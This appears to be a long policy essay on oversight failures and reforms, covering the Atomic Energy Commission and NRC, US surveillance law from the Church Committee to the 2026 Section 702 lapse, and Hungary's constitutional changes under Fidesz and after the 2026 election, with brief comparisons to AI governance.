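Congress replaced the 1946 law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which allowed private companies to build and own reactors. The new act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to *History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over reactor safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would inhibit the industry's growth. According to an official history on the NRC's website, most of the AEC's attention and money went to weapons and to promoting nuclear power, and regulation came third.

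A combined agency has some advantages. Its engineers know the technology, and it has reason to fear an accident because it wants the industry to succeed. But the commission also had reason to keep quiet about risks. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. An update in the mid-1960s suggested that the toll could be much higher, but the commission did not release it until 1973.

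Congress was no more detached from the nuclear industry than the commission was. In 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after two members of the Joint Committee, which limited total liability for a reactor accident to $560 million. Private insurers covered the first $60 million and the government promised the rest. The commission had estimated that an accident could cause $7 billion in damage, so the law left most of the possible loss with the public. Its defenders argued that no company would build a reactor without a limit. They may well have been right, but their argument concerned how to start an industry rather than how to oversee one.

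The Joint Committee had unusual power to correct the commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* notes that people have called the committee one of the most powerful in the history of Congress, and that it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could write legislation. It also had exclusive access to much of the information behind its decisions. This gave Congress experts who could question the commission in detail, but it also meant that other members had to take the committee's word for what the commission was doing.

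The committee's influence grew with the industry, and its members became advocates. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, quotes a history in which critics accuse the committee of a "proprietary interest" in nuclear energy. The limit on each party's seats did not help, because leading members of both parties favoured nuclear power. This weakness differs from the one that worries Levinson and Pildes, that legislators will not check a president of their own party. By 1974 many members of Congress felt poorly informed about nuclear matters, according to a White House file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library on a bill to make the committee report to Congress every year.

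People outside this closed circle did much of the checking. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, a history that Princeton University posted in 2019, recounts how Daniel Ford brought evidence about the planned Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a Boston-area group of critics. The commission's own safety advisers had said they thought the reactor would release too much radioactive material into the air. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's procedures violated a new law on environmental review.

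### What secrecy hid

In January 1994 President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate reports of unethical research during the Cold War. According to the publisher's description of its final report, *The Human Radiation Experiments* (1996), the committee counted nearly 4,000 experiments that federal agencies had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used very low doses of radioactive tracers, which doctors follow through the body. But between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium and told almost none of them what it was. Some of this research began before the Atomic Energy Commission existed, and other agencies sponsored part of it.

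In April 1947 an officer working for the commission told staff to classify as secret any document on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The definition of restricted data did not include embarrassment or legal liability. This is a clear case of drift, because Congress had granted the power to protect weapons information and officials used it to protect themselves. Patients could not complain because they did not know what had happened to them.

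The advisory committee concluded that, on the information available, the radiation itself had probably done less harm than the original secrecy and the government's later failure to deal honestly with the public. The American Institute of Physics's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes this judgement. The committee was comparing lost trust with physical injury, and nobody can measure both on one scale.

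The commission also withheld information about fallout from the about 100 nuclear tests that the United States conducted above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. Its monitors measured fallout beyond the site, yet a 1957 booklet told people living nearby that their best course was not to worry. The commission warned film manufacturers of fallout in advance so that they could protect their film, but it did not warn families whose milk might contain radioactive iodine. This was partly due to ignorance, because its scientists at first paid more attention to radiation from outside the body than to contaminated food. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the iodine could eventually cause between 10,000 and 75,000 thyroid cancers, though no test could show which cancers it had caused.

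Residents sued, and a federal judge ruled in 1984 that the government had negligently failed to warn people adequately. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because federal law protects the government from suits over discretionary policy decisions. Congress apologised and created a compensation scheme in 1990, 28 years after the last above-ground test.

### The split of 1974

The commission had tried to separate its two jobs internally. According to a history by Alice Buck, posted by the human rights group ICAAD, the commission put regulation under a separate director in 1961 and moved his staff to another site in 1963. But both branches still answered to the same five commissioners. In 1973 the commission asked Congress to separate them by law. By then, according to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs.

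President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate research agency both opened on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Congress also abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. The duty to keep Congress informed is now owed to every committee with jurisdiction over the department or the NRC.

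Congress had separated the promoter of nuclear power from its regulator, but the reform dealt with private reactors and left the government's own weapons plants largely outside the NRC's authority. The Department of Energy ran those plants and mostly supervised their safety itself. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over suspected environmental crimes.

### The successor's independence in 2025 and 2026

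On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which Clark (2026) calls the most sweeping reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in a generation (*How Trump's Nuclear EO Has Transformed The NRC*). The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a licence for a new reactor and 12 months to decide on a renewal, and the NRC loses fee income if it is late (POWER, *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*, 2026). It also directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*), which is uncomfortably close to the task Congress took away from the regulator in 1974.

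The NRC's capacity to inspect is also at risk. Nilsen (2026) reports an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent, although the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay (*Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). The White House proposed cutting the budget of the agency's inspector general by about a quarter. Trump also dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a cause, and the Supreme Court decides how far Congress can prevent such dismissals.

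Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, denies that the agency has lost its autonomy. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that he says independence "does not mean isolation" and defines success as "shovels in the ground". He promised senators that the agency would not rubber-stamp any application, and argued that AI data centres and industrial growth had made new power urgent. Congress also wants faster licensing, and passed a law to speed it up in 2024. All five seats on the commission are filled, and the rewritten safety rules must go through public comment and can be challenged in court.

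The legal separation of 1974 has therefore held, but the president now sets more of the regulator's priorities. A letter dated 18 September 2026 on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website supports efficiency but questions whether the NRC has studied the combined effect of revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. It also requests any formal dissents from NRC staff. If those dissents show that deadlines overrode safety findings, the agency will have drifted from its founding purpose without any amendment to its statute.

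### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of the 1946 control system depended on the physical properties of uranium and plutonium. Making enough for a bomb took enormous factories, officials could weigh the product, and the government already owned almost all of it. Companies built frontier AI with private money, so a government that wanted the same monopoly would have to buy or seize businesses that already have customers. A trained model is also a computer file, which a thief can copy without anything going missing. Once thousands of people had downloaded a model, no regulator could recall it the way the commission could recall plutonium from a careless laboratory.

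Advanced chips are a closer match to plutonium, because few factories can make them and inspectors can count them. But private firms own huge numbers of them and use most for harmless work, so a state monopoly on chips would affect much more of the economy than the monopoly on plutonium did.

Nuclear knowledge was easier to copy than nuclear material, and the government had less success controlling it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from stolen designs. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb compiled from public sources, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Making AI research secret from its creation would copy the part of this system that leaked information and concealed the experiments on patients.

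The scientists' movement is an easier model to follow. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the Federation as the inspiration for a coalition of AI researchers who would refuse certain uses of their work. Forethought argues that the researchers' high salaries show how much their employers need them. But the atomic scientists were asking Congress to take control from the army, and few of them had money at stake. Many AI researchers own shares in the companies they would be asking Congress to restrain.

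The commission's institutional failures could recur with AI. An agency ordered both to win an AI race and to certify models as safe would have the same conflict of interest, and a single committee of Congress with exclusive access to classified AI projects could become their advocate. A legislature could also adopt the 1946 act's 90-day delay by requiring a report on each new use of AI by the police or the military and forbidding the use until members had had 90 days to object. Congress replaced that act before the rule was tested on any commercial power reactor, so the delay's value is unproven.

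## Surveillance law in the United States, 1975 to 2026

The Atomic Energy Commission misused secrecy rules that Congress had written to protect weapons. Intelligence agencies are even harder to supervise because they need secrecy for most of what they do. The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, constrains them by forbidding unreasonable searches. It allows a warrant only for a particular place and particular things, and only when officials can show probable cause, meaning good factual grounds for suspicion. Its drafters wanted to prevent the general warrants that had let British customs officers search any house they liked.

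The Supreme Court extended Fourth Amendment protection to telephone conversations in 1967. In 1972 it ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups even when it cites national security, but it did not decide whether the same rule applies to foreign powers and their agents. Many of the later disputes concern Americans who talk to foreigners.

### What the Church Committee found

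In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War, although its founding statute barred it from any internal security role. Within weeks the Senate set up a select committee chaired by Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, with power to subpoena witnesses and documents.

The Church Committee found abuses under presidents of both parties. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. For about 30 years, three companies had supplied copies of millions of telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and its predecessors. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had run secret campaigns to break up political groups. In 1964 it mailed recordings from bugged hotel rooms to Martin Luther King Jr., with a letter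 that he read as urging him to kill himself. Officials had seldom considered whether such programmes were lawful, and Congress had rarely inquired into them.

A Democratic Senate investigated agencies under a Republican president, as Levinson and Pildes would predict, but the committee also exposed what those agencies had done under Kennedy and Johnson. Both chambers then created permanent intelligence committees.

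### The secret court of 1978

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 settled the question the Supreme Court had left open by generally requiring officials to get a judge's approval before wiretapping a foreign power or its agent inside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), they must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses, or is about to use, the line they want to tap. FISA also required reports to the new intelligence committees and made it a crime for officials to wiretap outside the law.

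The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears the applications. The Chief Justice picks its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts. The court meets in secret and normally hears only the government, because a suspect who knew of the hearing would try to avoid the surveillance.

Between 1979 and 2012 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications, and critics call it a rubber stamp. Its defenders reply that officials amend or withdraw weak applications before a judge can refuse them. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that nearly a quarter of the applications over three months changed substantially during review. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes two refusals in early 2025. In one, the FBI had not shown probable cause for a classified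 technique. In the other, the judges would not approve a plan to surveil drug traffickers until the agencies tightened their rules on handling Americans' information.

A judge who hears only one side can still recognize weak evidence, but she has a harder time rejecting a mistaken legal theory because nobody present has a reason to argue against it.

### Surveillance without the court

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the FISA court. The agency intercepted calls and emails between the United States and other countries when it suspected a link to al-Qaeda. It also gathered records of Americans' telephone and internet use in bulk. John Yoo, at first the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel with access to the programme, defended its legality by arguing that the president's war powers overrode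 FISA.

In 2004 new officials at the department read his work and concluded that part of the programme had no legal basis. Bush changed the programme after they threatened to resign. A few congressional leaders had received briefings but could not discuss them with colleagues or staff. The public learned of the interceptions in December 2005 from the *New York Times*, which had held the story for about a year at the government's request.

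Congress then brought the law closer to what the government was already doing. It passed a temporary statute in 2007 and the FISA Amendments Act in 2008, which created Section 702 and gave telephone companies immunity from lawsuits over their earlier help. Members debated and voted in public, so the change was legitimate in a way that Yoo's memos were not. But the immunity ended the main lawsuits that might have produced a ruling on the original programme.

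### Section 215 and the word "relevant"

The government brought its bulk collection of telephone records under a different provision, Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Congress passed the act in October 2001, and Section 215 let the FBI ask the secret court for business records and other "tangible things". From 2006 the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation.

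In May 2006 the government asked the court to approve the bulk collection under this section. It argued that terrorists' calls were hidden among everyone else's and that analysts could find unknown contacts only by searching the complete set, so the complete set was relevant. The court accepted the argument and ordered companies to hand over all their call records every day, including records of domestic calls. The records showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. The judges saw no constitutional problem, because in 1979 the Supreme Court had held that callers give up their privacy in the numbers they dial by sharing them with the telephone company. Officials later told reporters that the NSA was receiving less than a third of the country's records, because it had trouble handling mobile data.

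The court limited searches instead of collection. An analyst had to start from a phone number with a suspected link to terrorism, but could then follow its contacts for three steps. If each person had called 100 others, a single search could reach a million people. The NSA also broke the court's rules. In 2009 it admitted that it had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Walton made the agency seek approval for each search until it had fixed the problem.

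Almost nobody outside the government knew that "relevant" had come to mean this. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper said it did not do so wittingly. That June newspapers published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. In August 2013, after approving the programme for seven years, the court issued its first full opinion explaining why the statute allowed it.

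In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Officials answered that the records also helped them rule out domestic accomplices quickly, a real benefit but a modest one for a database of this size. Three of the board's five members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

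A federal appeals court in New York ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. It reasoned that the word "relevant" would limit nothing if it covered all records because some might prove useful one day. The government argued that Congress had approved this reading by renewing Section 215, but the judges replied that Congress could not ratify a programme that many members and the whole public knew nothing about. That is a strong answer to the view that long practice shows what the law permits, at least when the practice is secret. The judges did not decide whether the programme also violated the Fourth Amendment.

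In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request those connected to a specific person, account or device. The act also let the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hear outside lawyers on novel questions and required the government to publish the court's significant opinions or summaries of them. The NSA later gave up the narrower system after receiving records it had no authority to hold because of errors.

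### How Section 702 works

Section 702 began as the lawful replacement for part of Bush's programme and became the main source of dispute after 2015. It works in five steps.

1. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the court to approve broad categories of intelligence and the procedures for collecting it. The categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking.
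2. Analysts choose targets, who must be foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to have relevant information. No judge reviews the individual choices.
3. American communications companies hand over the messages of the accounts that the analysts have selected.
4. The agencies store the messages, including any that the target exchanged with Americans. They call this incidental collection.
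5. Officials search the stored messages, sometimes using an American's name, telephone number or email address. They do not need a warrant, but the search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024. The FBI receives messages only from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, about 3 percent of the total.

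The main dispute is over the searches. The government maintains that it collected the messages lawfully and may therefore search them, and ODNI stresses that a search brings in no new data. Critics answer that the FBI would need a court order to read an American's email directly, and that a search gets it some of the same messages without one. In 2019 the appeals court in New York held that a search of stored messages is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. Locke Step recounts in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous newsletter, that a judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI's searches for one resident's messages had violated the amendment, but still allowed the evidence. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

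### The FBI's searches about Americans

The government began publishing the FBI's figures with those for 2021. Each covers twelve months ending in November.

| Year | Search terms about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

According to an explanation in the Dayton Daily News, about 1.9 million of the searches in the 2021 figure concerned possible victims of attempted cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. The other searches numbered about a million.

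The FBI also changed its counting method. It at first reported nearly 3.4 million searches for 2021. When it published the 2022 figure, it began counting each term once, however often staff used it, and recalculated 2021 the same way, so every figure in the table uses the newer method. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the newer method hides repeat searches. The FBI also counts all 50 names in a batch of 50 if one belongs to an American, which raises the figures. Neither rule could account for a fall of more than 99 percent.

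In April 2022 the surveillance court described "persistent and widespread violations" by the FBI, in an opinion that the government published a year later. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports more than 278,000 improper searches. Staff had searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, crime victims and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Representative Darin LaHood, who led a group of members working on the law's renewal, said he was the subject of one search, according to CyberScoop.

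The FBI tightened its rules, and in April 2024 Congress wrote many of the changes into law. FBI staff must now justify each search about an American in writing and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit every search. Congress also banned most searches that look only for evidence of ordinary crime. But the same act widened the set of businesses that must help with surveillance. Goitein (2026), a critic who testified to Congress for the Brennan Center, says it now covers a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

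The fall in searches may also be smaller than it looks. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court found on 17 March 2026 that agencies were using filters to reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the 2024 law requires. An analyst could run a broad search and then narrow the results to one American. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that neither the audits nor the yearly count includes such searches. If so, the FBI's claim that more than 99 percent of its searches follow the rules covers only the searches it logged, and nobody outside the government knows how many it did not log.

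### The renewal fight of 2026

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date from the beginning, and the latest was 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes. In the early hours of 17 April, the House of Representatives rejected a five-year renewal with some reforms, and 20 Republicans then helped block Trump's version (Kim, 2026, *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*). Both chambers instead agreed to extend the law to 30 April.

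On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. The bill required lawyers to approve searches about Americans and included criminal penalties for misuse, but it did not require a warrant. To win over Republican holdouts, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached a ban on a digital dollar, which the Senate would not accept. The next day the Senate sent back a 45-day extension, which the House passed by 261 to 111 (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

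Congress reached no agreement in the extra weeks. Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, acting Director of National Intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the law while he held the post. The House rejected another short extension by 198 to 218 on 11 June, and Section 702 expired the next day.

The surveillance continued anyway, because the court had approved another year of it in March and the statute lets such approvals run their full term. Companies must keep handing over messages until 17 March 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government would then generally have to seek a separate court order for each target, as the 1978 act required. The expiry of Section 702 would restore much of the original constraint without any vote. In June, two Republican committee chairmen had asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising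 surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would revive the dispute of 2001 over whether a president can authorise surveillance that the statute does not.

The government wants FISA Section 702 restored before Democrats take over Congress in January. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that three senior officials wrote to Congress in November warning that delay would put lives at risk. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also testified that month that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. The two statements are compatible because Clayton was worried that companies might stop complying. Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would deny members a separate vote on a warrant requirement. Negotiators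 had not settled the matter by 18 November.

Members of Congress have had to debate this without the court's March ruling. The government had 180 days to publish the opinion or a summary, and by late October it was more than six weeks late.

### An oversight board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can no longer review Section 702 as it reviewed the telephone records. It needs three of its five seats filled to conduct business, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed its Democratic members, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. A judge overturned two of the dismissals in May (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July while the government appealed.

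The board still appears to lack a quorum. Its *Events and Press* page for 2026 shows only Williams acting as a member, most recently in September. Staff can finish projects that an earlier board approved, and the page announces a critical report on how the FBI ranks threats. But the board cannot open new investigations, according to The Record, so it could not begin one into the search filters.

### Whether oversight worked

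Representative Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, calls Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance programme. He told Wired that he had seen "zero evidence of abuse" under the current administration, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). There is a good case for his view of the system, because Justice Department reviewers found the FBI's improper searches without needing a leak, the court condemned them, the government published the opinion, and Congress changed the law. Recorded searches fell sharply.

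Critics point to the programmes that outsiders exposed. Hersh's reporting led to the Church Committee, the *New York Times* revealed Bush's programme, and Snowden revealed the telephone records programme. In each case, some officials who were supposed to check the agencies already knew about the surveillance and had approved it or kept quiet. Journalists also broke the news of the March 2026 ruling, which that month's official fact sheets on Section 702 did not mention.

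Both accounts fit the evidence because they describe different failures. The system has been fairly good at catching staff who break the rules of an approved programme, though it took years to catch the NSA's list and the FBI's searches. It has been bad at stopping the government from adopting a secret legal theory that makes a programme lawful on paper. Auditors who check searches for compliance don't question the rules themselves. Opposing lawyers are best placed to do that, but they can't challenge a legal interpretation that is kept secret from them.

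The auditing has also weakened. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general put the FBI's compliance at 98.6 percent, but found its auditing office understaffed and could not conclude that the FBI's problems were over. The FBI was merging that office into another division at the time. Himes's confidence therefore relies on checks that the executive has since reduced.

### Purchased data and AI analysis

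FISA and the Fourth Amendment mostly restrict how the government obtains information. They place few limits on how it analyses the information it already has, and hardly any on the information it buys.

Companies collect location records, browsing histories and other personal details from phone apps and websites, and data brokers resell them. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden in 2021 that it did not think this ruling applied to data it bought, because nobody had compelled the seller. The House passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Defenders of the purchases argue that the FBI should be able to buy what any advertiser can, and the best answer is that the FBI, unlike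 an advertiser, has the power to arrest people.

Until recently, the shortage of analysts gave people protection that the law did not. An agency might hold location records for a million phones, but it could not pay someone to study each one. An AI system can work out where each owner sleeps, works and worships, match the addresses to names and flag everyone who attended a protest. In a November 2026 letter to Congress, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, more than two dozen civil liberties groups wrote that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance partly because of the same gap in legal protection.

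AI also weakens the safeguards on Section 702, which apply to searches that use an American's name or other identifier. An analyst could ask a model to read a foreign target's messages and summarise the political views of everyone who wrote to him. The request contains no American's name, so the FBI might not count it as a search about an American, even if the summary describes dozens of Americans. The analyst would still need to expect the request to produce foreign intelligence, but no one would have to write a justification for each person in the summary.

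A warrant requirement would help only if Congress defined a search by what the official learns rather than what he types. The March 2026 ruling seems to move in that direction. According to press accounts, the court held that narrowing a set of results to one American's messages is itself a search about that person. If this reasoning survives the government's appeal, it could also apply to a model that picks out an American from a larger set. The reasoning would not cover purchased data, because the court supervises only surveillance under FISA.

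## Hungary's constitution since 2010

Hungary's governing party weakened the limits on its own power in public, through published laws and recorded votes, whereas American agencies stretched surveillance law in secret. The party had enough votes to change the rules that constrained it, so it seldom had to break them.

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's right-wing party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won about 53 percent of the party-list vote but 68 percent of the seats in parliament (263 of 386). Most of the difference came from the 176 single-member districts, where several parties split the opposition vote and the alliance won all but three seats. Hungary has no upper house, and two-thirds of parliament could amend the constitution in a single vote, without a referendum.

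The two-thirds rule was supposed to make rival parties bargain. A 1995 amendment required a four-fifths vote to adopt the rules for drafting a new constitution, but the new majority repealed it in July 2010 with a two-thirds vote.

### What two-thirds of parliament could do

In April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, with votes from the governing parties alone. By then they had weakened the Constitutional Court, the main check on any majority in a one-chamber system. I-CONnect's *How to Evade the Constitution* recounts how Fidesz changed the election of judges so that it no longer needed opposition support, then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. Fidesz named seven judges in its first year and a half in office. After the court struck down a retroactive tax in 2010, parliament also stopped it from reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget.

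Fidesz filled other watchdog posts for long terms. Péter Polt, a former Fidesz candidate, became chief prosecutor for nine years. A new National Judicial Office took over appointing court leaders, and parliament chose Tünde Handó as the office's president, also for nine years. Her husband was a Fidesz politician who had helped draft the Fundamental Law. Some of these officials could stay on after their terms until two-thirds of parliament agreed on a successor, so an opposition that won an ordinary majority could not replace them.

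The same two-thirds threshold also protected policies. Pieńkowski (2026), in *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*, counts around 60 laws on key state institutions that only two-thirds of parliament can change. Hungary had such laws before 2010, but the new ones also covered taxes and pensions. Orbán told an Austrian newspaper in 2011 that he wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments on economic legislation.

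### The retirement of the judges

Hungary lowered the mandatory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 on 1 January 2012. Judges who had already passed 62 had to leave by 30 June, and those who turned 62 during the year by 31 December. The change affected about a tenth of the judiciary, including four of the five presidents of appeal courts and 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges.

The government gave two reasons for lowering judges' retirement age, and the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both in *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012). The first was to give all public servants the same retirement age. The court accepted that aim but noted that Hungary was about to raise its general pension age from 62 to 65 over eight years, while it lowered the judges' age by eight years at once. Judges had no time to prepare for a pension at least 30 percent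 below their salary. The second reason was to make room for younger lawyers. But eight age groups would leave in 2012 and only one in 2013, so there would be many vacancies in the first year and few in the next.

The Hungarian Constitutional Court (2012) had already annulled the retirement rule on 16 July 2012, with effect from 1 January that year. However, the oldest judges had left two weeks earlier, and the annulment did not cancel their dismissal orders. According to Diritti Comparati's *The final blow to the Hungarian law lowering judges’ retirement age*, each of 234 retired judges had to sue to get their jobs back. Two judges from Kaposvár won an order for reinstatement that October, although the National Judicial Office had argued that courts could only declare a retirement unlawful, not order reinstatement.

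The government's replacement bill set judges' retirement age at 65. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Mandatory retirement of judges* notes that the bill also barred judges over 62 from nearly all leading posts and offered nothing to those already dismissed. JURIST's *EU official* (2013) reports that in April 2013 the EU's justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, was still urging Hungary to reinstate them. A law from that spring let them choose between reinstatement and compensation, but a former court president could reclaim the presidency only if it was vacant. The European Commission (2013) closed its case in November.

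Hungary lost in two courts but kept much of what the law had achieved. The Commission had sued under a directive against workplace discrimination, which treats a judge as an employee who has lost a job. Compensation therefore satisfies such a claim even if a government appointee now runs the judge's old court.

The timing suggests that the government wanted the vacancies for political reasons, though this is hard to prove. A letter to Reding from Hungarian civil liberties groups, published by TASZ (2011), describes a June 2011 law that froze appointments to leading judicial posts until 1 January 2012. On that day, Handó's office took over the appointments, and András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, lost his post three and a half years early. He and other court presidents had warned in April 2011 that the retirement rule would damage the judiciary. The European Court of Human Rights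 ruled in 2016 that Hungary had violated his rights, but he did not get his post back either.

### States of emergency since 2020

Hungarian law lets the government suspend statutes by decree during a "state of danger". The government declared one in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and parliament let it rule by decree with no end date. The government gave up these powers in June but declared a new state of danger in November, which lasted until the end of May 2022. Days before it ended, parliament amended the Fundamental Law to allow a state of danger because of war in a neighbouring country, and the government immediately declared one over the war in Ukraine. Parliament kept extending it into 2026.

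Hungary faced real crises in a deadly pandemic and a war in neighbouring Ukraine. But the government also used decrees to tax the windfall profits of banks and other companies and to restrict teachers' strikes, and parliament later wrote the strike rules into ordinary law. The extensions had expiry dates, but these offer little protection when the party that uses a power also controls the vote to renew it.

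### Facial recognition at banned assemblies

In 2021 parliament banned the "depiction or promotion" of homosexuality to people under 18. In March 2025 it prohibited assemblies that broke this rule, including the annual Budapest Pride march. Members received the bill on a Monday and passed it the next day, according to *Hungary bans Pride parade in crackdown on LGBTQ+ community* (Than and Komuves, 2025). A month later parliament amended the Fundamental Law to put children's protection above every other right except the right to life, which made a constitutional challenge harder.

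The 2025 law also allowed the police to identify participants with facial recognition and fine them. An officer could send a picture from the march to a state forensic institute, where software would compare the face with the state's identity-document photographs. Police could already fine people they stopped, but only a few at a time. The software let them identify thousands of people afterwards, so anyone deciding whether to march had to assume they would be identified.

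The dispute under EU law was partly about whether the police were identifying people in real time. The EU's AI Act forbids police to do this in public, except in a few situations such as a search for suspects in serious crimes. Attending a banned march is a petty offence. The government could argue that comparing still pictures later was not real-time identification. Digital rights groups answered that the system could return a match while the march was still under way. They also argued that EU data protection law allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary, which would rule out the practice. The second argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on how long the software takes.

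The march went ahead in June 2025 and drew its largest crowd ever, according to The Journal's *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years* (2026). Police then said they would not fine the marchers, so the size of the crowd protected them before any court did. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the original content ban in April 2026, nearly five years after parliament passed it.

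### The 2026 election and what followed

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a centre-right party led by the former Fidesz member Péter Magyar, won 53.18 percent of the list vote. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) gives it 141 of the 199 seats, against 52 for Fidesz and its ally. Fidesz won almost the same share of the vote in 2010, and both times the electoral system turned it into more than two-thirds of the seats. With nine fewer seats, Magyar could have formed a government but not changed the constitution or the entrenched laws. Poland's governing coalition took office in 2023 without such a majority, and presidents allied with the previous government have blocked much of its judicial reform.

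Tisza used its majority quickly. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting from 1990. This excludes Orbán, who has served 20 years. Parliament also removed the constitutional basis of an office that had investigated foreign-funded organisations. Republika's *Унгарскиот парламент го ограничи максималниот мандат на премиерот на осум години* also reports that if any of the 34 public-interest foundations created under Orbán closes, the state will recover its assets. Those foundations control 21 universities.

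A second amendment, on 13 July, ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had elected. iDNES.cz's *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta* (2026) reports that it also restored the retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges and the court's power to review budget laws. Sulyok signed the amendment and stepped down. In August parliament elected Baka, the dismissed Supreme Court president, as head of state.

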